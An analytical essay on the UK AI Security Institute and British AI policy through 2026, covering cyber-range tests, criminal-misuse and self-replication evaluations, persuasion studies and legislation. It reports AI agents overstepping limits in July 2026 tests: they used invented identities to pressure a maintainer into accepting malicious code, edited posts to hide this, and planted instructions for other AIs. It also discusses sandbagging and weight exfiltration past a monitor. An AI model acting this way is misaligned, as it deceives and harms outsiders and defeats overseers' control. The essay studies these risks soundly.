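The objection to the spring results was that the simulated network had no active defences. AISI responded with Zero Energy, which its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as the institute's hardest range to date. The range simulates a firm with secret commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, the National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its defences, and the designers did not deliberately include a way to break in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports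 that a successful run typically cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) sets out the many caveats AISI attached to this result. Testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to detect and respond to intruders, and it lacked the cloud services, real users and clutter of most organisations. A set-up error also gave the models more internal access at the start than intended. That error matters most, because getting inside is often a large part of an attack. Zero Energy shows what these models can do to a small, fairly well-protected network once they have a foothold. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

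AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the 2026 results provide less evidence about a novice's chances of success than its uplift studies could. They are relevant to both misuse and loss of control, because an agent that can get through a network on its own would have much the same skills whether a criminal had instructed it or it was acting without instructions. AISI lists its report on Zero Energy under "Cyber & Autonomous Systems", a category that combines cyber misuse with "autonomous systems", the institute's term for loss of control.

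AISI reports on its home page that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove many of its safeguards, so developers and governments have perhaps half a year to prepare between when a dangerous skill first appears and when it becomes available without effective controls.

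AISI has published these results with the names of the models, which it had withheld in May 2024. It has been more open about cyber tests than it was under its old name, whatever Kyle meant in Munich about keeping test results from the public.

### Criminal misuse

The criminal misuse team, the focus of Kyle's announcement, set out its methods in the agenda. It works with the Home Office, police and national security bodies to identify how criminals might use frontier AI and where a model would help them more than the internet or the dark web already does. The team wrote that it was uncertain which crimes AI would increase most.

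Its main test measures whether models comply with criminal requests. AISI and its partners in government wrote questions asking for technical help with crime, some openly harmful and some that might have an innocent purpose. One asked how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. Researchers reworded the questions to make a larger set, put them to several models, and used another language model to sort the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. If a model often gave substantial help, that would mean its developer had done too little to train it to refuse.

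The agenda contains no scores from this test, and AISI acknowledged the test's limits. It used only text, so AISI's first evaluations did not cover voice cloning or deepfakes, which had featured in Kyle's speech. The team also wanted to test models that generate sound, images and video. Each question was asked only once, and the test measured whether a model was willing to help, not how much its help would benefit a criminal. A model may explain a fraud using only information that any search engine would return. The team planned human uplift studies to measure that benefit.

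Child sexual abuse material had an even less settled place in the institute's research. The government's press release of February 2025 presented it as part of the new team's work with the Home Office, but three months later AISI's agenda mentioned it only as an "emerging area" that the institute was exploring. This is not evidence of neglect, since the subject is legally and practically hard to study in an ordinary laboratory.

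### Measuring the skills for self-replication

AISI needed a different approach for loss of control because nobody can realistically test a catastrophe. Its autonomous systems team borrowed methods from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers start from a failure and work backwards to its possible causes. The team starts from an ability that could defeat human control, breaks it into smaller skills and tests each in simulated environments, such as mock websites and networks.

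The agenda's main example is self-replication, which would require a model to, for instance, obtain computing resources or pass an identity check. The team had built a set of 50 such tasks for the agenda. One tests whether a model can take a copy of a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI system noticing.

Success on simplified versions of these tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to more than 60% by mid-2025, according to BABL AI. The Trends Report groups them with basic "precursor" skills and simplified research on AI itself. General ability also grew, with the success rate on hour-long software tasks rising from below 5% in late 2023 to above 40% by the time of the Trends Report.

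AISI also said that self-replication in the real world remained unlikely. One reason is that the tests were simple, and another is that a model must succeed at every step. If replication took five independent steps and a model managed each one 60% of the time, it would complete all five in only about 8% of attempts. A model that could retry failed steps would do better, and one that was weak at a single step would do much worse. The International AI Safety Report found uneven results across steps, which makes the worse outcome more likely. Outside a laboratory, companies and police would also try to shut the copies down.

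These tests cover a model's capabilities, such as copying itself, but not its disposition to use them. DSIT had thought a system would need both to escape control. The techUK summary reports growth in the precursors but no evidence of harmful or spontaneous behaviour. In the agenda, AISI planned to test disposition, including whether models try to preserve themselves or subvert the controls on them. Such tests are harder to design because a rare tendency may not appear in a small sample.

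The institute was particularly worried about sandbagging, in which a model performs badly on purpose. A model might do so only when it recognises that it is being tested, or wait until after the usual testing period. If models did this, every success rate AISI publishes could be too low, including those for weapons and hacking. Researchers are looking for signs of sandbagging in models' written reasoning and in the activity inside their networks, and are trying to prepare for models whose reasoning people cannot read.

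### The tests of July 2026

The strongest evidence on disposition came by accident from a hacking test. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges, with access to the live internet and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of those runs, some of them against real people and organisations.

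| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project. It invented online identities and used them to press one of the project's volunteer maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Agents also sent messages to real people, tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to follow, and publicly offered to cooperate with agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

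The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the runs within an hour. The institute acknowledged that it had no system designed to monitor tests as they ran, and that in several cases only an alert person had stopped the agent from succeeding.

About a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs went wrong, but this does not mean the model misbehaves a fifth of the time. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused its accounts, so the runs were not independent. The conditions were also unusual. The models ran with their filters off, which is not an option for the general public, and the instructions did not forbid the agents to approach people outside the test.

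AISI attributed the behaviour partly to its own test design. In some runs, a prompt wrongly implied that no solution existed within the rules. Near-impossible tasks probably encourage a model to look for solutions outside the rules, but AISI found the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed. The agents were pursuing the goal the testers had set, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. None broke out of the protected test environment or attacked AISI's own systems.

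The hardest question is whether the agents knew that their targets were real. AISI's evidence on this is mixed. In its technical report, quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, the institute calls it "uncertain to what extent" the model recognised this. An agent that thought it was playing a game with invented characters would have badly misjudged its situation, while one that knew the truth would have been willing to deceive strangers to finish a task. AISI planned an independent review with METR. It published a detailed account but, according to Scientific American, declined the magazine's requests for an interview.

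The July incident is hard to place under the 2023 headings. Nobody misused the models, since the testers had permission to run them and did not ask them to attack outsiders. It was not loss of control in the full sense of DSIT's paper either, because the agents did not seek lasting influence and AISI could stop them within an hour. It comes closest to the second severe risk from Seoul, for which ministers listed manipulation and deception among the ways a model might evade oversight. AISI wrote that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authority in research settings, as well as from people who misuse public models. The Zero Energy tests later in the year ran with the internet switched off.

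### Whether loss of control shrank

The institute's work on loss of control did not shrink after the renaming. At Bletchley Park it had relied largely on partners to demonstrate the danger. By spring 2025 it had its own set of 50 replication tasks and separate teams for control and alignment, and the Alignment Project brought in outside funding. The term also returned in the UK AISI Trends Report, which has a chapter called "Loss of control risks".

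It is less clear whether loss-of-control research grew relative to misuse research. AISI deliberately left its dual-use science out of the agenda and does not publish all its methods, so outsiders see more of its alignment research than of its work on biological weapons. AISI also added a criminal misuse team. The public record supports the claim that loss-of-control research expanded, but not that it overtook misuse research.

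The record also does not show that ministers wanted the expansion. Kyle kept the subject in AISI's remit, which allowed the work to continue, but models also became much better at acting alone in these years, which would have led any institute of this kind to expand such work. Most of the evidence still comes from tests, and AISI's researchers have not observed a system in ordinary use resisting its operators' attempts to stop it.

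By November 2026 the institute's directors were nevertheless worried enough to write to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who used their warning to call for international action. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) judged that AI which improves itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Unlike DSIT in 2023, the directors took a position. They described themselves as highly uncertain, but told Burnham that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

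## Societal harms in British policy since 2025

Several British bodies now deal with the societal harms that DSIT grouped together in October 2023. Regulators handle bias under older laws, a government unit monitors AI's effects on jobs, and Ofcom regulates some harmful material under online safety law. AISI stopped working on bias, as Kyle had announced, but continued to study how AI changes what people believe and feel, which is the subject of some of its largest published experiments.

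### Bias and the regulators

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had planned research on bias but had done little of it, so there was little to stop. *Navigating the uncharted* does not list bias among the priorities of AISI's Societal Resilience team. The team does want to monitor how healthcare and the justice system use AI, which could bring the subject back indirectly.

Several regulators enforce the existing laws that Narayan had pointed to. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the Equality Act 2010, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which covers automated decisions based on personal data. Ofcom oversees online platforms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, opened an inquiry into AI in July 2025. All three regulators sent witnesses to the committee on 4 February 2026, according to the transcript in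 *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

These regulators usually act late. The Joint Committee on Human Rights later wrote in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that the regulators cannot test an AI system before its release or prevent a release they consider too dangerous. Since AISI no longer covers bias, no public body looks for it in models before release. The regulators are also short of money. The EHRC has a frozen budget of £17.1 million for all its work on equality and human rights, Computer Weekly reported, while AISI has around $80 million for AI alone.

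The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the general restriction on organisations making significant decisions entirely by machine. Organisations that do so must offer safeguards, such as ways to contest a decision and have a person review it.

### Jobs

Labour market disruption was the most tentatively stated of the three societal harms in 2023, and the government still mostly monitors it. In January 2026 ministers announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit to track the technology's effects on employment and advise on how to respond, but the unit has no power over employers.

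AISI has largely avoided studying AI's effects on jobs. Its systemic safety grants were open to research on labour markets, but its Societal Resilience team lists jobs only among the wider risks it would like to monitor. AISI explained in its Trends Report that it studies societal impacts "closely coupled with capability progress" rather than "more diffuse economic or environmental effects".

That distinction is not very convincing for jobs. Whether a firm still needs a junior programmer depends partly on how long a software task a model can finish alone, which AISI measures. But a test score cannot show whether firms hire fewer people. That takes data on vacancies, pay and employment, which other parts of government are better placed to collect. The division of labour is defensible as long as the people who study jobs use AISI's results.

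### False information, chatbots and synthetic images

The Online Safety Act, the main British law on the information environment, became law on 26 October 2023, the day after DSIT's paper came out. It requires platforms and search engines to reduce illegal content and protect children, and Ofcom can fine companies that fail to do so. Companies do not have to remove legal falsehoods, but the Act makes it a crime to knowingly send a false message intending to cause real harm.

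The Act therefore covers part of what DSIT called disinformation and very little of what it called a degraded information environment. A chatbot that confidently gives a wrong answer usually breaks no online safety rule. Many private conversations with chatbots also fell outside the Act, and in February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Kyle's promised ban on creating sexual deepfakes of people without their consent became law in 2025. Both measures deal with crime and abuse and don't address DSIT's broader fear that people would stop trusting true information.

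AISI's research on elections has so far given little support to that fear. AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had asked conversational AI about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In an experiment, it compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot to people who searched the internet themselves. Both groups came to believe more accurate statements and fewer false ones, and the changes were almost the same size in each group. AISI warned that other studies had found otherwise and that the question remained open.

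In June 2026, UK AISI published RealityTest, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when a user asks. It covers five languages, in both text and speech. In AISI's 2024 survey, most respondents wanted customer service chatbots to be open about being AI.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The voters in AISI's election study were asking for information, but AISI's larger experiments tested chatbots instructed to change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. The team came from AISI and several universities, and the study later appeared in *Science*, according to UK AISI.

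Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model for up to ten exchanges, and rated it again. The team used 19 models and 707 issues, chosen to be politically balanced. It measured persuasion by comparing these participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

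The researchers then compared several possible sources of persuasive power:

- *Size.* Ten times more computation in training went with a gain of about 1.6 points.
- *Later training.* Two versions of GPT-4o of the same estimated size differed by 3.5 points, which the researchers attributed to the way OpenAI had refined the newer one.
- *Personalisation.* Giving the model information about the participant added about 0.4 points on average and never more than one.
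- *Instructions.* Models that received the simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to use facts and evidence by 10.6.

The small effect of personalisation is the most surprising result, since DSIT had worried in 2023 about campaigners writing a separate message for each person. Governments should worry more about who can train or instruct a model than about personalisation. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, generate at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaigner could do this on modest equipment and without any company's safeguards.

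Greater persuasiveness also came with lower accuracy. The researchers used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims, and rated 81% of them accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination they could identify shifted opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and almost 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

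The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making many claims. A model told to make up facts was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones, so persuasiveness seems to depend on how many claims a model makes. This doesn't fit neatly into DSIT's division between accidental and deliberate falsehood, because a campaigner who sincerely believes in a cause and asks a model to argue for it as strongly as possible may spread a lot of false information without meaning to.

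### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI persuades better than skilled human persuaders, which the 2025 experiments had not shown. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with either a person or an AI system, usually for about 14 minutes, and did not know in advance which they would get.

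For the human side, the researchers picked strong amateurs through a tournament with 1,154 entrants and hired 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters helped to choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much opinions shifted compared with people who had a neutral chat.

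| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Of the people who first opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

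Coaching helped the debaters a little. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed how the AI would have replied at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment, shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. It disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

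This suggests that the AI was more persuasive because it wrote more, and that it had no special insight into people. It also limits the finding to text, since a canvasser on a doorstep doesn't have to type and the researchers did not test speech or in-person meetings.

The researchers also tested whether the conversations changed what people did. They gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The sums are small and the participants had not earned the money, so the experiment is better evidence of relative skill than of how much a real charity would raise.

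The September 2026 follow-up weakens the more alarming readings. The researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments, usually about ten months later, and 2,782 responded. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was undetectable. Neither the canvassers nor the AI had a lasting effect on donations. One conversation with a chatbot therefore changes most people's politics very little in the long run, but the follow-up does not show what happens to people who talk to one every day.

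### Emotional reliance and overdependence

In a survey of 2,028 people that matched the make-up of the British population, UK AISI found that 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. About 8% did so every week and 4% every day. In July 2026, the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* also reported growing use of AI for personal guidance.

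To see what dependence might look like, AISI examined an online forum for users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters. During one outage, users posted more than 30 times as often as usual. Many described anxiety, restlessness and lost sleep, which they compared to withdrawal. The posts come from the people most upset by the outage, so they do not show how common dependence is.

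A month-long trial with about 3,500 people gives better evidence on causes. AISI's researchers varied how strongly the models sought a relationship with the user and how much contact participants had with them. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reported that people came to seek the AI's company more while enjoying it less. Participants became most attached to models that sought a relationship to a moderate degree. Emotional conversations improved people's mood at the time but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. Companies that train models on what users like in the moment may select for this pattern.

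According to the AI Security Institute, the Societal Resilience team has four priorities: emotional dependence, fraud and crime, instability in financial markets, and overreliance on AI in critical systems such as energy grids. All four fit poorly under DSIT's list of societal harms. Under the 2023 framing, fraud counted as misuse and overreliance as the slow route to loss of control.

The team's work on finance shows how it studies that slow route. For the Trends Report, UK AISI classified more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI agents to financial services by how much each let an agent do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions, not just read data. AISI counted only public listings and did not check whether the tools worked as advertised. It measured how much power developers are offering AI agents, not how much people have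 handed over.

### Why persuasion survived and bias did not

DSIT partly treated influence over people's opinions as a societal harm, but it also fits the headings that ministers kept. AISI studies manipulation and deception as "human influence", and these count as misuse when a fraudster or a hostile government gives the instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues named disinformation, scams and coercive influence campaigns among the uses of a highly persuasive model.

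Influence could also contribute to loss of control, because an AI system that cannot get past a technical barrier may be able to persuade a person to let it through. Gausen called influence a "weak link" in other dangers, including the theft of model weights and loss of control. In another experiment by her team, with 16,000 people, AI systems were better than humans at extracting secrets in a game, even though players had an incentive not to share them with an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a system with the wrong goals could try to persuade the people who audit it. In July 2026, an agent in one of AISI's cyber tests used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code.

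This explanation is an inference, because nobody at AISI has publicly compared persuasion with bias in this way. It fits the government's actions. Ministers ruled out work on bias by name, and ten months later the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) listed human influence, cyber security and biology among the subjects of AISI's tests.

The explanation has a weakness, because bias could have met the same test. DSIT itself had linked discrimination to alignment, and a biased model used in thousands of hiring decisions could cause the kind of widespread harm that AISI looks for. Persuasion is also the more political subject, since the models in these experiments argued about immigration and tax. If ministers wanted to keep a government laboratory out of politics, it was odd to drop bias tests and keep experiments on voters' opinions. Persuasion research probably continued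 because a persuasive machine looks like a threat to the country, while a biased one looks like unfairness within it.

### The Joint Committee's call for a law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights made bias central to the debate again when it published its report on AI on 14 September 2026. The government's promised bill would have done little to address the committee's concerns. According to UK Parliament, one witness told the committee that ministers had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would leave out the effects of systems already in use. Other witnesses criticised the government's "deregulatory" approach, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*.

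The committee focused on three rights: equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. It found that AI systems are prone to discriminate unfairly because of their training data and how companies develop and use them. People often do not know that AI has influenced a decision about them, so they cannot challenge it. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* also records the committee's finding that existing law places most responsibility on organisations that use AI and too little on developers.

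According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, MPs and peers warned not only of societal harms but also that AI systems can ignore or override instructions, and cited the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The committee thus discussed discrimination and loss of control together, as DSIT had done in 2023. The lawyers' summaries of the report do not list job losses among the main risks.

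The committee asked for an AI bill that covers every sector and sets stricter duties for riskier systems. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that everyone from the designer to the final user would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights, and their duties would depend on their role. High-risk systems might need approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). The committee also wanted stronger protection against automated decisions. It argued that a "human in the loop" is no safeguard if that person lacks the information or independence to question the machine.

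The committee proposes making some uses of AI illegal. Candidates include subliminal techniques, software that infers emotions, and improper profiling or use of biometric data. A public consultation would settle the details. Mondaq reports that the committee also proposes banning the development of very powerful systems such as artificial general intelligence. A single independent statutory regulator would write codes of practice and punish breaches.

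A regulator that can examine models before release would close the gap that Kyle's decision left and have the legal authority that AISI lacks. But Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, point out that one body may not understand how hospitals and law firms use AI as well as their own regulators do, and that an Act would take time. Discrimination also often depends on how a model is used. A developer can measure whether a model ranks CVs differently when only the names differ, but cannot know how much weight an employer will give the ranking. The committee's graded duties deal with part of this problem. The ICO was less worried about the existing rules and told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy and data protection were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

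Ministers had until 14 November 2026 to reply. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had already answered questions in person in February, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records. By late November, the deadline had passed "with no commitments", according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. It is unclear whether ministers replied without promising anything or did not reply at all.

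The campaign group and others wrote to the prime minister and the AI minister to protest what they called a continued failure to base AI regulation on human rights. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, had accused the government of lacking urgency. TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reports his argument that, in such a fast-moving industry, a government that waits to see what happens will notice the growing risks too late.

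## Summit diplomacy and British security policy in 2026

Britain signed the closing declaration of the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, a year after refusing to sign the one in Paris. The declaration contains little about AI agents that act outside their operators' control, the subject that dominated British AI policy later that year. By late November a cyber security bill before Parliament covered the "loss of oversight or control" of such agents, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted the G20 countries to agree that people must always stay in control of AI. Ministers had still not introduced the frontier AI law that Labour promised in 2024.

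### The New Delhi declaration

Britain went to India's AI Impact Summit mainly to talk about the benefits of AI. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, led the delegation. UKRI, the public body that funds British research, quoted him on earlier cancer diagnosis, shorter backlogs in public services and more than £1.6 billion of investment in AI.

More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It is voluntary and has seven themes, including access to computing power, skills, science, energy efficiency, and secure and trusted AI. Under the last theme, the signatories treat security mainly as a condition for people to trust and use AI. They rely on voluntary measures by industry, technical tools and shared good practice, and do not single out weapons, cyberattacks or systems that evade human oversight. The text is less specific about what could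 go wrong than those from Seoul and Paris. Ministers in Seoul described two severe risks, and the Paris signatories at least called AI's effect on information a risk.

Britain's signature in New Delhi is hard to reconcile with the reasons the government gave for refusing to sign in Paris in 2025. The government had complained about the Paris text's treatment of global governance and national security, and the New Delhi text is not much fuller on either. The government could reply that security now had its own theme. But the United States had also refused in Paris and signed in New Delhi, which fits the view that Britain did not want to take a different position from the United States over a non-binding text.

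### A new name for the network of institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes, which grew out of the Seoul summit, had already dropped "safety" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The new name describes the institutes' shared work, which is mostly joint testing and agreeing on methods.

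Politics probably mattered too. The British and American institutes had both removed "safety" from their names earlier that year, so a network named after safety institutes no longer fitted two of its largest members. A name about measurement also doesn't commit members to a view of which risks matter, a question the leaders in Seoul had left open as well. Australia's member is still called the AI Safety Institute, so the word has not been abandoned across the network. By May 2026 the British government was using the network's new name in announcements such as DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

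### The offer to "middle powers"

Liz Kendall, who had replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary, spoke about technology and national security at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, on 28 April. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026), she credited the institute with having long argued that technology is a defining feature of national security. The same day, she told reporters that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

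Britain's contribution was AISI, which had tested Claude Mythos Preview that month. Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, and promised that Britain would publish good practice on evaluating models when the network next met, in July. She also insisted that none of this weakened the "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States. Reuters noted that five American companies control about 70% of the world's computing power for AI.

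Australia signed an agreement a month later. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister for AI under Kendall, met his Australian counterpart in Canberra on 25 May, and they agreed that their institutes would exchange information on frontier models, do research together and possibly lend each other staff. DSIT mentioned cyberattacks repeatedly in its announcement and named no other specific danger.

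The government was not yet offering new domestic rules. Westminster Brief records that when Narayan was asked in the Commons on 20 May how the government ensured that AI was developed responsibly, she gave three answers: AISI, a growing industry of firms that check AI systems for others, and "robust regulation at the point of use". Regulation at the point of use leaves AI to the existing regulators and places no duty on the company that trains a model.

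### The dispute over access to models

Narayan's tone changed over the summer, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In early August he told Reuters that the government would consider regulation to force companies to submit models for testing before release "if the right mechanism and lever changes in time". He said public safety mattered more to him than "obsessing only with the mechanism". ITPro's *Reports*, which relayed the interview, also quoted him as calling Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique", shared only with the United States.

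In September, news reports said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In a letter published the same month, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

The extent of Washington's responsibility is not fully settled. Infosecurity Magazine stated as fact that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States. The Indian Express more cautiously described reports of a request and noted that British ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The letter proves only that one company withheld one model from everyone abroad, which it might have done without being asked. But the official account of how testing resumed suggests that Washington had a say. The Emirati state news agency WAM (2026)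 reported that Narayan said on 12 October that AISI was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

He named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When reporters asked about the earlier difficulties, he said that Britain and the United States had a long relationship built on trust, but that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but did not say that it had regained access to Mythos 5.1.

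The dispute exposed a weakness in the voluntary system that critics of the delayed AI bill had mostly not discussed. They had worried that a company might refuse to cooperate, but in September the refusal may have come from a foreign government, and a British law could have done little about that. Parliament can make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but an American company given conflicting British and American instructions would have little reason to put the British ones first. Narayan raised a related point in his October speech, asking what meaningful control the British state could exercise over technology developed elsewhere and calling this "also a question of democratic power".

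### Narayan's speech of 12 October

By then Narayan had a more senior post, as minister of state for AI. He said at Imperial College London's science and technology incubator that it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyberattack like a recent one on Australian healthcare, in which an OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It took months for anyone to detect and disclose the breach.

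Narayan's most concrete promises were about the government's own computers. He, the security minister and the cyber minister would lead an urgent effort to use frontier AI to find weaknesses in public systems before attackers did. Two pilot schemes had helped to identify and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities, though WAM called these "potential" vulnerabilities and some other accounts omitted the word. Infosecurity Magazine reported that officials had used frontier AI at a series of internal hackathons to find over 400 software flaws, which were then repaired. Narayan also said that a central monitoring service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. These figures concern ordinary security faults and do not show whether the government could stop an autonomous agent.

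Narayan announced that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) would "develop robust ways" to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. In July, agents in AISI's own tests had approached real people on the internet, and its security staff had to stop the runs. Narayan also said that the government would change the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect organisations against "loss-of-control" risks and AI-powered threats. The changes would cover reporting serious incidents and near misses, and reducing AI risks to essential services.

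He also said developers should listen when their own scientists warned of severe dangers, and should investigate unexpected behaviour. "And if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system," he said, as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The companies had made a very similar promise in Seoul in 2024.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had also criticised AISI's renaming, found almost no firm commitments in the announcement. She pointed out that the government would "consider", "explore" or "look at" each measure, and that the result was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even incident reporting might apply only to victims, such as a hospital or power company, and not to the firm whose model had caused the incident. The law firm HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*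 (2026) confirms her description of the wording. It summarised the official release in the same tentative verbs and added that ministers would work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and operators.

Businesses responded more favourably, though they wanted different things. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks welcomed the attention to early detection and warned against heavy-handed regulation. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, thought a duty to report would achieve little unless organisations also monitored their agents while running, because companies were disclosing breaches months late. Both companies sell security products and stand to gain from such monitoring, but the Medicare case supports Swaelens's argument.

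### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The bill that Narayan wanted to change was written to update the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018, not as an AI law. Those regulations require operators of critical services to protect their computer systems. The government introduced the bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025. A minister explained in the Lords that it extends the rules to data centres above a certain size, larger firms that run IT for other organisations, and companies that manage large flows of electricity to smart appliances (Westminster Brief). Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face higher fines.

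MPs passed the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill on 16 June 2026, and peers examined it in committee on 1 and 3 September (UK Parliament, 2025). Members of both Houses tried to add AI to the bill long before the government did.

Ben Spencer, a Conservative technology spokesman, moved one of the earliest of these amendments on 5 February. It would have required organisations reporting an incident to state whether it involved a previously unseen kind of failure in an autonomous or adaptive system, even if somebody had prevented the harm (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026)). This is close to the near-miss reporting that Narayan said eight months later he would look at.

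A more ambitious proposal followed in June. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have let ministers obtain "last-resort" powers for an AI emergency. Reports on possible causes of such emergencies would have had to cover hostile uses of AI, AI systems able to carry out cyberattacks on their own, and the development of systems that could "escape human oversight", including superintelligent ones. These causes correspond to misuse and loss of control in DSIT's 2023 paper.

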